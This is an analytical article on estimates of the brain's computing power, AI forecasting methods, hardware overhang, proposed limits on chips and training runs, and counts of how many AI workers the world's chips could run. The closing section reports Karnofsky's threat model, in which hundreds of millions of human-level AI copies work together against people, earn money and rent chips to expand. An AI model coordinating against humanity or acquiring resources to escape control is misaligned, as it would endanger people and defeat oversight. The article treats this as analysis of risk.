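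One reply to Alexander disputes this, arguing that the shift to reasoning models, which use more computation for each answer, is the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had taken about a hundred times as much as the last. A commenter answered that using more computation for each answer had brought perhaps two years of progress almost for free, but can't continue for long because it soon costs more than hiring people. Cotra's formula does leave out the computation used for answers, since it covers only training, but whether using more of it amounts to a new paradigm depends partly on how the term is defined.

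They also disagree about whether it makes sense to average such different anchors. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. This is because, counting up from the lowest anchor, the weights reach half their total within this medium horizon. The reply argues that two bad estimates on either side of a third are no evidence that the third is good.

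It adds that such rough estimates work when each factor is only slightly off. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. A single factor that is wrong by a factor of a thousand spoils the estimate, and Cotra's horizon alone ranges over nine orders of magnitude. This is a good objection to treating her median as precise, but a weaker one to using the model at all, because computation grows fast enough that even large errors shift the forecast by a limited number of years.

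Two other critics came closer to finding the actual mistake. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, chiefly the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms only in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

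### Forecasting without the brain

METR's time horizon is the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. Many recent forecasts extrapolate the growth in this horizon to a length that would be enough for a given milestone. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself.

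This method needs no brain estimate, but the necessary horizon is also a guess. Three working months is about four times as long as three working weeks, so choosing the longer figure adds two doublings. If horizons double every four months, that moves the forecast eight months later, far less than the uncertainty that the mechanistic range adds to Cotra's date. It is harder to determine whether METR's tasks represent real work. Alexander cautions that the necessary horizon could be a very different number on METR's scale. That scale is also near its limit, since by May 2026 METR put one model's horizon at 16 hours or more and considered its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

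Other forecasters look at how much AI speeds up programming, since faster programming could speed up AI research. But writing code faster may not bring results sooner if researchers still have to wait for experiments. Forecasters can also use AI companies' revenue, calculating when it would equal a substantial share of the world's total wages if it kept multiplying. Revenue shows that customers find the systems useful, but it can also grow because more people buy them, even if the systems can't do more.

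Crox's 2025 recalculation still depends indirectly on the brain estimate, because Davidson's model builds on Cotra's. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, praised Cotra's model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. No prominent forecasting model built from scratch in 2025 or 2026 seems to use the brain's FLOP/s as a main input.

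## Could human-level AI run on a single chip, and what would follow?

Moravec and Kurzweil tried to predict when the hardware for human-level AI would arrive. Some researchers think this hardware already exists and only the software is missing, a situation they call a hardware overhang or compute overhang.

The argument treats the brain estimate as an upper bound on the computing power a machine would need with the right software. If one ordinary chip already delivers that many FLOP/s, then once the software exists, people could copy it within days to chips they already own. The more chips they own by then, the more abrupt the change would be.

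Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2023 that it might be safer to reach AGI early, before so many chips pile up. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, thinks it is too late for that, because the overhang already exists if a gaming GPU is enough to run human-level AI.

### Byrnes's gaming GPU

In January 2023, Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090 could run human-level AI at human speed. He estimated an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he means able to invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann could. Both estimates are for three years after the method for building such AI becomes widely known, when people have had time to make it efficient.

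He reached this view by revising Carlsmith's inputs downwards. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the higher count seems to rest on an unexplained number in a neuroscientist's talk and on a calculation that rounds up several times. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. These figures give 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses each second, and he counts one FLOP for each, while Carlsmith allows up to 100. He then divides by 100, his guess at the saving from writing the brain's algorithms directly. Taken literally, this would reduce the requirement to 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, which is why he calls 10^14 a very conservative upper bound.

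In a note added in December 2025, Byrnes illustrates the hundredfold saving with the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a nearly perfect imitation needed a 3-gigahertz PC. Another program, which simulates every transistor of very old games, could not run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest PC of 2011. The example shows that exact copying can take far more computing power than rough imitation, though even the rough imitation needed about eight times the console's clock speed.

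The RTX 4090 performs about 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, slightly less than Byrnes's upper bound. That equals about eight brains if the brain estimate is 10^13 FLOP/s, a twelfth of a brain at 10^15, and less than a thousandth at 10^17. Byrnes's conclusion therefore holds only if the brain estimate is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range or better software greatly reduces the computation required. The card's matrix units are faster, but Cannell's objection about sparse networks applies to them.

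Chess gives some reason to expect that human-level AI could need much less computing power than the brain. Paul Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's could beat people at chess. In a rough check, Byrnes found that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thinks that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

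Byrnes also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that the brain uses some principle that saves a great deal of computation, and that researchers fail to find it and use brute force instead. Causes nobody has thought of are the next most likely, followed by a mistake in his argument about memory. He lowered his probabilities slightly after reading Cannell's criticism of a draft. His corrections of June 2024 left them at 75% and 85%.

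Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, extends the claim from running human-level AI to training it. He expects human-level AI to be based on the same principles as the cortex and to arrive probably in 5 to 25 years, and he doesn't expect language models to reach that level. He guesses that training this different kind of AI would take a thousandth of the computation used for the language models of 2022. He offers no new calculation and refers readers to his earlier post.

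That post does give a reason to think training could take much less computation. A person who becomes a competent engineer at 20 has by then used about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of engineering work takes. Byrnes attributes to Holden Karnofsky an estimate that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. The human ratio shows that learning with far less computation is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to knowing how to do it.

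### Much less computing, or much more?

Yudkowsky thinks far less computing power would be enough. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level intelligence and speed for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually managed this on a home computer from 1995, though he didn't know whether it would take them a hundred years or a thousand. Such a computer did roughly 10^8 operations a second, a hundred thousand times less than the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

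Byrnes knows of no written justification for these claims. He finds plausible the objection that a 286 is too slow to perform even a few operations on every pixel of a live video. He also doubts that a mind could store enough about the world in the 16 megabytes of memory a 286 can address.

The blog post *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues more generally against large overhangs, on the grounds that programmers have usually needed only a short time to find out what new hardware can do. They reached the limits of old Atari consoles long ago, and no engineer could make a modern game engine run on one. This is good evidence about games, where programmers knew what they were trying to produce, but weaker evidence about human-level AI, because nobody has yet written an efficient version to compare with.

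Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect the requirement to be much higher than Byrnes does. Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked them how much computing power it will take to match human intelligence at about human speed, if anyone manages it by 2075. When Byrnes wrote, the median answer was 3×10^17 FLOP/s, at least 3,000 times his upper bound. By autumn 2025, Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019) showed a median of 1.6×10^17 FLOP/s from 126 forecasters. Reaching that speed would take 160 H100s running at their 16-bit peak.

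The combined forecast is spread widely around its median. The middle half runs from 3.5×10^14 to 5.4×10^19 FLOP/s, a factor of about 150,000, which is wider than Carlsmith's whole range. The forecast also puts a 7% chance on less than 10^12 FLOP/s.

Byrnes found only one specific argument for such high numbers in the discussion. It came from Aguirre, who would be surprised if evolution had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit on energy use. Byrnes replies that a nerve fibre uses energy all along its length to carry a spike from one place to another, which involves no computation.

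He suspects that some forecasters assume algorithms won't improve much. They may also be forecasting a different machine, since the Metaculus question sets a lower bar than von Neumann's abilities, and Byrnes thinks a huge language model might meet it by brute force. But GPT-5 uses at most about 5×10^12 FLOP/s at human thinking speed, which is 30,000 times below the median forecast. GPT-5 isn't human-level by the question's definition, so this doesn't refute the forecast, but a model would have to be much larger than GPT-5 to need 10^17 FLOP/s.

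### Would the first systems fit on one chip?

The first human-level AI might need a large cluster, even if later versions could run on a gaming GPU. Byrnes allows three years for improvement, so his probabilities don't cover the first version.

The first human-level AI would probably need many chips if developers build it like today's most capable systems. These systems often get better results by using more computation per task. OpenAI's o3, at a high setting, cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle, enough to rent an H100 for about 1,100 hours at October 2026 rates. The models are also too big to fit on one chip. Storing Kimi K3 takes the memory of 18 H100s.

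Ordinary work takes less computation. GPT-5 uses 10^16 to 6×10^17 FLOP on a software task that takes a person an hour. Spread over that hour, this averages 3×10^12 to 1.7×10^14 FLOP/s, or no more than about two RTX 4090s can deliver at their 32-bit rate. Gaming PCs can't run such a model mainly because they have too little memory, and hobbyists can't make one mainly because training is too expensive.

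A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that early versions of a new, brain-like kind of AI would also need a lot of computation, perhaps a thousand times as much as a human brain performs in a lifetime, to match top experts. Developers would combine them with language models and run them in the data centres they had already built. The commenter therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

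The commenter's evidence comes partly from Go. DeepMind's Go programs would have needed perhaps 30 to 300 times more computation to get from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best player, if the developers had properly adapted the program to the amount of computation available at each stage. In chess and Go, programs also took many years to pass through the range of human ability.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold inefficiency would last three to four years. At the threefold annual improvement they attribute to algorithms alone, it would last a little over six. These rates come from language models, and progress might be faster if AI systems did much of the research themselves.

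Byrnes rejects the assumption that human-level AI will appear first on the biggest clusters. Researchers run far more experiments on small machines than on large ones, so a start-up or a university group could find an algorithm that improves much faster with scale. Either might bring it to human level on whatever hardware it had, instead of spending months adapting it to a giant cluster. He expects the step from an obscure method to superintelligence to take 0 to 30 person-years and at most about two calendar years. He argues that once people broadly understand how the cortex learns, they can draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the details.

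The commenter has the better evidence, because today's useful language models came from years of steady improvement and growing clusters. Byrnes can fairly answer that this record covers only one kind of AI. But his case for a sudden jump relies on an algorithm that nobody has found, so there is little reason to be confident that its first version will work well, whether or not it is efficient.

### Regulating chips and training runs

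Many proposals for controlling AI depend on its need for large amounts of specialised hardware, which governments can find and inspect. AI that could run on a single gaming GPU would be much harder to control. Nvidia had reportedly sold 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly to individuals, by the time of Byrnes's 2023 post. He thinks that preventing their misuse would take something like totalitarian surveillance.

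One response is that a large cluster will always run a more capable AI than a single GPU, so responsible developers could stay ahead of careless ones. Byrnes doubts they would use that advantage well enough. The ability needed to start a pandemic doesn't depend on whether someone else has a more capable system. He notes that governments have far more resources than any laboratory but have not banned experiments that make pathogens more dangerous.

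A detailed plan for limiting computing comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
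| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Holding more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The agreement's limits are low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. DeepSeek R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would prohibit a new model trained on that scale. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The authors consider the rules enforceable because advanced AI development needs thousands of such chips.

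That is true of language models, but a machine that learned as efficiently as a person could avoid most of these limits. The next table assumes that training such a machine takes as much computation as a brain performs in 20 years, and that 16 H100s run at 30% of their 16-bit peak.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Training computation (FLOP) | Status under the agreement | Training time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
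| 10^13 | 6×10^21 | No approval needed | 15 days |
| 10^14 (Byrnes's upper bound) | 6×10^22 | Approval needed | 5 months |
| 10^15 | 6×10^23 | Approval needed | 4 years |
| 10^17 | 6×10^25 | Prohibited | 420 years |

At Byrnes's upper bound, the developers would need approval, but they could train the system in five months on hardware that nobody monitors. At 10^17, the limit on chips would be enough to stop them. The assumption about learning matters even more than the brain estimate, since no known method learns as much as a person from so little. Cotra's lifetime anchor, which allows for the inefficiency of algorithms in 2020, is 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the prohibited level.

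Byrnes expects researchers in practice to use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks. Ten chips is below the limit the agreement sets on what anyone can hold, and at 30% utilisation the computation would total about 4×10^21 FLOP, which needs no approval. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could do this, so knowing where the giant data centres are and what they run would help only a little.

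Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms could make limits on hardware ineffective. Their proposed agreement would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers would help enforce these restrictions. They warn that new ways of developing AI could still weaken the agreement, and that monitoring may become harder the longer governments wait.

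If Byrnes is right, regulators would have to rely mainly on these restrictions on research. He thinks they would fail, because the dangerous research consists of people testing small models and publishing the results. He cites an earlier American attempt to restrict the export of an algorithm. The algorithm spread anyway, and the courts found the restriction unconstitutional.

The case for limiting chips is stronger if the commenter is right that the first human-level systems will need large clusters. The limits would then block the earliest route to human-level AI, and researchers would have to make their algorithms hundreds or thousands of times more efficient before 16 H100s were enough. That could take years, especially if the restrictions on research slowed them down.

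*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a blog post from May 2026, warns that MIRI's limit, which it gives as 15,840 teraFLOP/s (the dense 16-bit rate of 16 H100s), could permit harmful AI while ruling out ethical AI. An AI that reliably avoids harming others may need more computing than one that doesn't, because it has more to work out. The post acknowledges that this matters only if an AI built without the limit would have a reasonable chance of being ethical. One commenter considers that chance infinitesimal. Another argues that research could reduce the computing that ethical AI needs, so a ban would be useful while that research continued.

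Someone who thinks a single machine is enough for human-level AI could instead try to limit the power of every machine. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* calls it almost certain that a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, is safe and that a top-ten supercomputer is not, but says no field of research could locate the boundary between them. *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans* proposes a limit at about the level of 1985 computers, and its author would willingly switch to a computer with 512 kilobytes of memory and an 8-megahertz processor. If Yudkowsky's guesses are right, that limit might stop human programmers from building human-level AI, but perhaps not a superintelligence that could make do with a 286 processor.

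## How many human equivalents could the world's chips run?

Several writers have gone beyond asking whether one chip could do a person's work and have estimated how many people's work a whole company's chips, or the whole world's, could do. A human equivalent is the amount of machine work that counts as one human worker's. All of the estimates come from the same division:

human equivalents = available computation ÷ computation per worker

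Estimates range from thousands to billions of human equivalents. They differ partly because they are for different years, and partly because people define the available computation and the computation per worker differently. The available computation can be the whole world's, one company's, or that of the chips that trained a particular model. The computation per worker can come from a brain estimate or from the number of tokens a model needs to do a person's work.

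### The world's stock of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to 2×10^22 FLOP/s. The table divides this total by the brain estimates and by the computation GPT-5 uses.

| Worker | FLOP/s per worker | Human equivalents at peak throughput |
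|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10^13 | 2 billion |
| Brain, middle estimate | 10^15 | 20 million |
| Brain, high estimate | 10^17 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5 at human thinking speed | 8×10^11 to 5×10^12 | 4 to 24 billion |
| GPT-5 doing an hour's software work in an hour | 3×10^12 to 1.7×10^14 | 120 million to 7 billion |

The brain rows assume that someone has software as good as a brain's, and the GPT-5 rows cover only work that GPT-5 can do.

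Some of these chips were not yet running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. At 30% utilisation, they would do the work of 3.6 to 4.8 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Chips can run day and night, while a person works about eight hours a day, so each brain-equivalent could do three people's jobs, bringing the total back up to 11 to 14 million workers.

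Memory could lower the count much further. A network with 10^14 connections fills the memory of 1,250 H100s, so 20 million H100s could hold only 16,000 such networks if each learned from its own experience and therefore needed its own weights. If the copies shared their weights, each would need about two H100s, and the same chips could run about 10 million copies.

The world's stock of computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would grow tenfold about every two years. The number of brains it could run at peak throughput would then pass the world's population of about 8 billion in early 2027 if a brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s, in 2031 if it needs 10^15 and in 2035 if it needs 10^17. Growth may well slow before the later dates. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

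No AI developer controls most of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, they probably used less than half of the world's total. The rest were used for things like choosing what people see on social media and running smaller developers' models. One company could therefore run fewer workers than all the world's chips could.

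### Epoch AI's count of digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number a worker would need.

The first of Epoch AI's two estimates of the daily tokens started from hardware. OpenAI then had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate, and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. At 5% to 30% utilisation, with 4-bit numbers on the chips that support them and 8-bit numbers on the rest, those chips could do about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens.

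The second estimate started from usage of the models. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, and that growth suggested about 4 billion by September. If each message used 4,000 tokens, and businesses that connect their own software to the models added another 25%, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion. As a check, it noted that Google's models reportedly processed about 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or over 30 trillion a day, although that count may include input as well as generated text.

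It also used two rules for the tokens per worker:

| Rule | Tokens per eight-hour day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| A person thinks at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of a person's software work | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

The first rule treats one of GPT-5's tokens as worth one token of human thought. The second is based on work GPT-5 did, but only on software tasks. Epoch AI combined them because it did not know how the exchange rate varies across other kinds of work. Its median of 7 million is close to the middle of the second rule's range.

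Multiplying an hour's tokens by eight may also understate what a full day's work requires. Eight separate one-hour tasks are easier than one eight-hour task, in which an agent has to keep track of more context and recover from its own mistakes. The conversion is uncertain even for work that companies already give to agents. One informal model of AI's energy use initially put a workday's output at about 140 million tokens. Its author cut this to around 10 million after seeing data on real work by Claude Opus 4.7. Most of those tokens are stored input, so they are not directly comparable with the tokens Epoch AI counted.

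Epoch AI compared its result with a count based on the brain's computing power. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use 8.6×10^19 FLOP in 24 hours, so 10^25 FLOP a day would run about 116,000 such brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. It says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate of 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000.

A factor of three in that gap arises because the calculation runs the brain for 24 hours a day, while the digital worker does eight hours' work. With an eight-hour day for both, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, and the gap is 20-fold. The remaining gap arises because GPT-5 uses much less computation for a task than a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would. The two methods would agree if the brain's work took about 5×10^13 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range.

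If all 20 million H100-equivalents in the world ran GPT-5 as OpenAI's 480,000 did, the study's median estimate would rise from 7 million to about 290 million digital workers, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. This estimate covers only work that GPT-5 can do.

### A forecast for 2030

A 2024 online forecast estimated how many copies of the first AGI its developer could run. It assumed that the developer would reuse the chips that trained the AGI, and that training would take 100 days. For 2030, it used an Epoch AI projection that electricity supply would limit the largest possible training run to 1.9×10^29 FLOP. Spread over 100 days, that is 2.2×10^22 FLOP/s.

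Dividing by a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 22 million AGIs. To run that many with chips at 40% utilisation, the developer would need about 55 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025.

Another of the forecast's methods gives about 6 billion AGIs for the same year. It starts from an estimate that ChatGPT had 26 million users a day, each receiving 15 answers of 2,000 tokens. That averages 9 million tokens a second, or the output of 675,000 workers at ten words (13 tokens) a second each. A training run of 1.9×10^29 FLOP is about 9,000 times as large as GPT-4's. If the chips available to run models grow by the same factor, and each token still takes the same amount of computing, the number of workers grows 9,000-fold.

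The two results differ by a factor of nearly 300 because they assume different amounts of computation per worker. The estimate of 22 million uses a figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The estimate of 6 billion works out at about 3.6×10^12 FLOP/s per worker, which is within the range for GPT-5 at human thinking speed. Which estimate to use therefore depends mostly on whether a worker's computation is based on the brain or on a language model.

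The assumption that computation per token stays flat looks reasonable so far, because it has not clearly risen since GPT-3. The allowance of 13 tokens a second looks too low, because it amounts to 48,000 tokens an hour, less than half of what GPT-5 uses for an hour of software work. At GPT-5's rate, the estimate of 6 billion would fall to between 300 million and 3 billion.

The authors allowed for this problem by including a separate factor for how much a model achieves with each token. If an AGI needed a hundred times as many tokens as a person, there would be a hundredth as many human equivalents. They also tried assuming that the computation needed per token rises in proportion to the computation used for training. Under that assumption, larger training runs add no human equivalents, and the count is only 8,000 to 90,000. They considered this their least convincing method.

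They dropped the ten highest and ten lowest results and averaged the rest, which gave 61 million. They then multiplied this by 24 to account for machines running around the clock, several developers, and the use of all chips for running models, which gave 1.5 billion. The average has little meaning because it mixes methods that contradict one another and covers every year from 2025 to the mid-2030s.

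One commenter objected to counting only one developer's chips, arguing that a company with an AI that could do any remote job would earn enough from each chip to outbid everyone else for the world's cloud computing. The commenter would therefore divide all the world's computing, including home PCs, by 10^14 FLOP/s. The paper had argued that rival AI companies would already have taken the chips, but the commenter replied that if those rivals also had AGI, the chips would be running it whoever won the bidding.

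### Other rules of conversion

In one of the earlier counts, Tom Davidson estimated that training GPT-4 took 3×10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or about 3×10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, the same chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies producing 10 tokens a second each. He expected each new generation to multiply the number of copies by ten, because a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data takes 100 times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run. GPT-5 probably uses no more computation per token than the 10^12 FLOP he assumed for GPT-4, so the number of copies may have grown faster than he expected.

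Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, based his estimate on prices. In the chapter "From AGI to Superintelligence" of *Situational Awareness*, he expected the leading developers to have tens of millions of A100-equivalents by 2027, each worth about $1 an hour. GPT-4 Turbo cost $0.03 per thousand tokens, so $1 bought 33,000 tokens, and the chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. Assuming that people think at 100 tokens a minute, he calculated that the chips could do the work of about 200 million people, or 100 million if half of the chips were reserved for experiments.

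His two conversions err in opposite directions. Developers charge more for tokens than the computing costs them, so an hour of a chip's time probably yields more tokens than $1 buys. But 100 tokens a minute is only a fifth of the thinking speed Epoch AI used, and GPT-5 uses 17 to 170 times that many tokens to do an hour's software work. At GPT-5's rate, a trillion tokens an hour would do the work of 1 to 10 million people.

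In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky bases his count on Cotra's model and assumes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 FLOP to train and runs at 10^14 FLOP/s. The computation used for training could then run it for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which he describes as several hundred million copies running for about a year each. If training had taken 100 days, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once. Using the 10^16 FLOP/s that Cotra assumed for a transformative model would reduce his count from 300 million copies to 3 million.

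Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, counts running copies instead of workers. In Dean's forecast, the leading AI company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers in 2027. That is enough for 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second early in the year and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end. (The forecast's summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed for the end of the year.)

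Dean measures capacity by memory bandwidth and calculates the tradeoff between the number of copies and their speed. In one example, 1,000 specialised chips could run 440,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The faster copies produce about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much work they do unless their speed is also given.

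The last column of the table assumes, for every count that uses tokens, that machines work day and night and need as many tokens as GPT-5 does for an hour of software work.

| Count | Year it applies to | Worker assumed | Original count | Count at GPT-5's token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 | 11,000 to 110,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a workday | 7 million | 0.8 to 8 million |
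| Aschenbrenner | 2027 | 100 tokens a minute | 200 million | 1 to 10 million |
| Dean | 2027 | One copy at 230 to 430 tokens a second | 300,000 to 600,000 | 0.25 to 9 million |
| 2024 forecast, flat costs | 2030 | 13 tokens a second | 6 billion | 0.3 to 3 billion |
| 2024 forecast, brain method | 2030 | 10^15 FLOP/s | 22 million | Not based on tokens |
| Karnofsky | About 2036 | 10^14 FLOP/s | 300 million | Not based on tokens |

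The two counts for 2027 originally differ by a factor of several hundred, but they largely overlap when both use the same rule for what counts as a worker. Better models may need fewer tokens than GPT-5 for the same work, and harder work may need more.

### Economic growth

Some people use these counts to argue that AI could make the economy grow many times faster. As Epoch AI explains the argument, a shortage of workers limits growth, and companies can double the number of AI chips in a year, though nobody can double the human population that quickly. If AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce could therefore grow as fast as the supply of chips.

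Epoch AI says its own figure of seven million workers would be too small for explosive growth even if AI could do every job. That is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's working population is hundreds of times larger. A count scaled up to all the world's chips would be large enough to matter, but most of those chips already have other uses.

Missing skills are a bigger problem for the argument at present. Current models can't do some tasks that people can, however many tokens they use, and running more copies doesn't help. If a model can do only nine of the ten tasks in a job, a person still has to do the tenth. Epoch AI therefore limits its count to tasks AI can already do, and expects the count to become more meaningful as models learn to do more.

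One reader of a related discussion questioned whether "human equivalents" is a useful unit. An AI system might be ten times better than people at running many experiments quickly but only slightly better at long chains of difficult thought, so the number of people it could replace would depend on the work. Someone pointed out in reply that the count is still valid as a minimum if the system is better than the best experts at everything, because one copy could then replace a person at any task. No system in 2026 meets that condition.

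### Faster AI research

AI companies employ few people compared with the number of copies they could run, so the effect on AI research could be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper claim that a laboratory with AI able to replace all its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. They think such a workforce could develop vastly superhuman systems in less than a year.

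Aschenbrenner makes a similar case. He expects 100 million automated researchers to make ten years of algorithmic progress, which he puts at five orders of magnitude, in one year. His conclusion requires only a tenfold speedup from about a million times the research effort, so it could hold even if the count is much too high. One million automated researchers would still be thousands of times the few hundred researchers he attributes to a leading laboratory.

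As ideas get harder to find, progress requires more researchers. According to *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), the labour needed to keep improving computing power grew only 18-fold (about four doublings) while computing power grew a million-fold (about 20 doublings). Shulman argues that if AI systems had been doing the research on that computing power, the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the need for them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, extends the claim to other fields, arguing that AI able to substitute for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

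But automated AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Dean expects the leading company to use 35% of its computing for experiments by late 2027, compared with 6% for running the automated researchers. Adding more researchers would leave too few chips to test their ideas, so in this forecast the useful number of workers is well below the number the chips could run.

Aschenbrenner considers this the most important obstacle. He accepts that a million times as many researchers would not make a million times as much progress, but thinks they could use the same chips at least ten times more effectively. They could check each experiment for mistakes before running it, and colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding simple errors and low-value experiments would save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects. They could also test more ideas at small scale. The original Transformer, the design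 behind today's language models, took only eight GPUs and a few days to train.

Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with the best counterargument. Tens of thousands of academics already do machine learning research, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories. If adding researchers sped up progress so much, we would expect these academics to contribute more. Academics usually have far fewer chips, which fits the view that experiments are the main constraint. Aschenbrenner's estimate of a tenfold gain is plausible, but it rests on his own judgement and informal conversations, and the number of available workers is not evidence for it.

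### Fewer, more expensive workers

The large counts also depend on the first AI able to replace top experts being cheap to run. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* that it may be very expensive if it relies on heavy computation for each task, as OpenAI's o3 did.

As a rough illustration, he supposes that such a system arrives in about three years and costs $3,000 per hour of work, ten times as much as an expert paid $300 an hour. A leading company might then have $15 million worth of computing an hour, enough to run 5,000 copies. Because the copies could work about four times as many hours as people do, they would equal 20,000 experts.

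The $15 million an hour assumes that OpenAI's spending of about $5 billion a year triples annually for three years. This part of the calculation has held up well. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president expected the company to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. If spending tripled again, it would reach about $17 million an hour in 2027. The tenfold cost is only an assumption, and the count changes in direct proportion to it.

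Greenblatt does not expect the shortage to last, and thinks it could end within three months. GPT-4o mini was trained only about a year and a half after GPT-4, and it was about 100 times cheaper and perhaps as capable overall. That is roughly a 20-fold improvement a year, and he thinks AI systems that help with research could speed it up. At 50-fold a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million in a year.

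Even a short period of scarcity could matter, because by the time expert-level work became cheap, the same company could spend more per task to run fewer systems that were well beyond any human expert. Greenblatt also notes that a company might get more from its chips by running many weaker systems than a few at expert level. His objection therefore weakens the claim that hundreds of millions of AI researchers would appear at once, but not the broader claim that AI could greatly speed up research.

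### Machine populations that outnumber people

Karnofsky uses his count to argue that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. Several hundred million copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. He argues that if they had human-level skills and worked together against people, their numbers would be enough to make them dangerous. They could earn money, rent more chips and grow to billions of copies.

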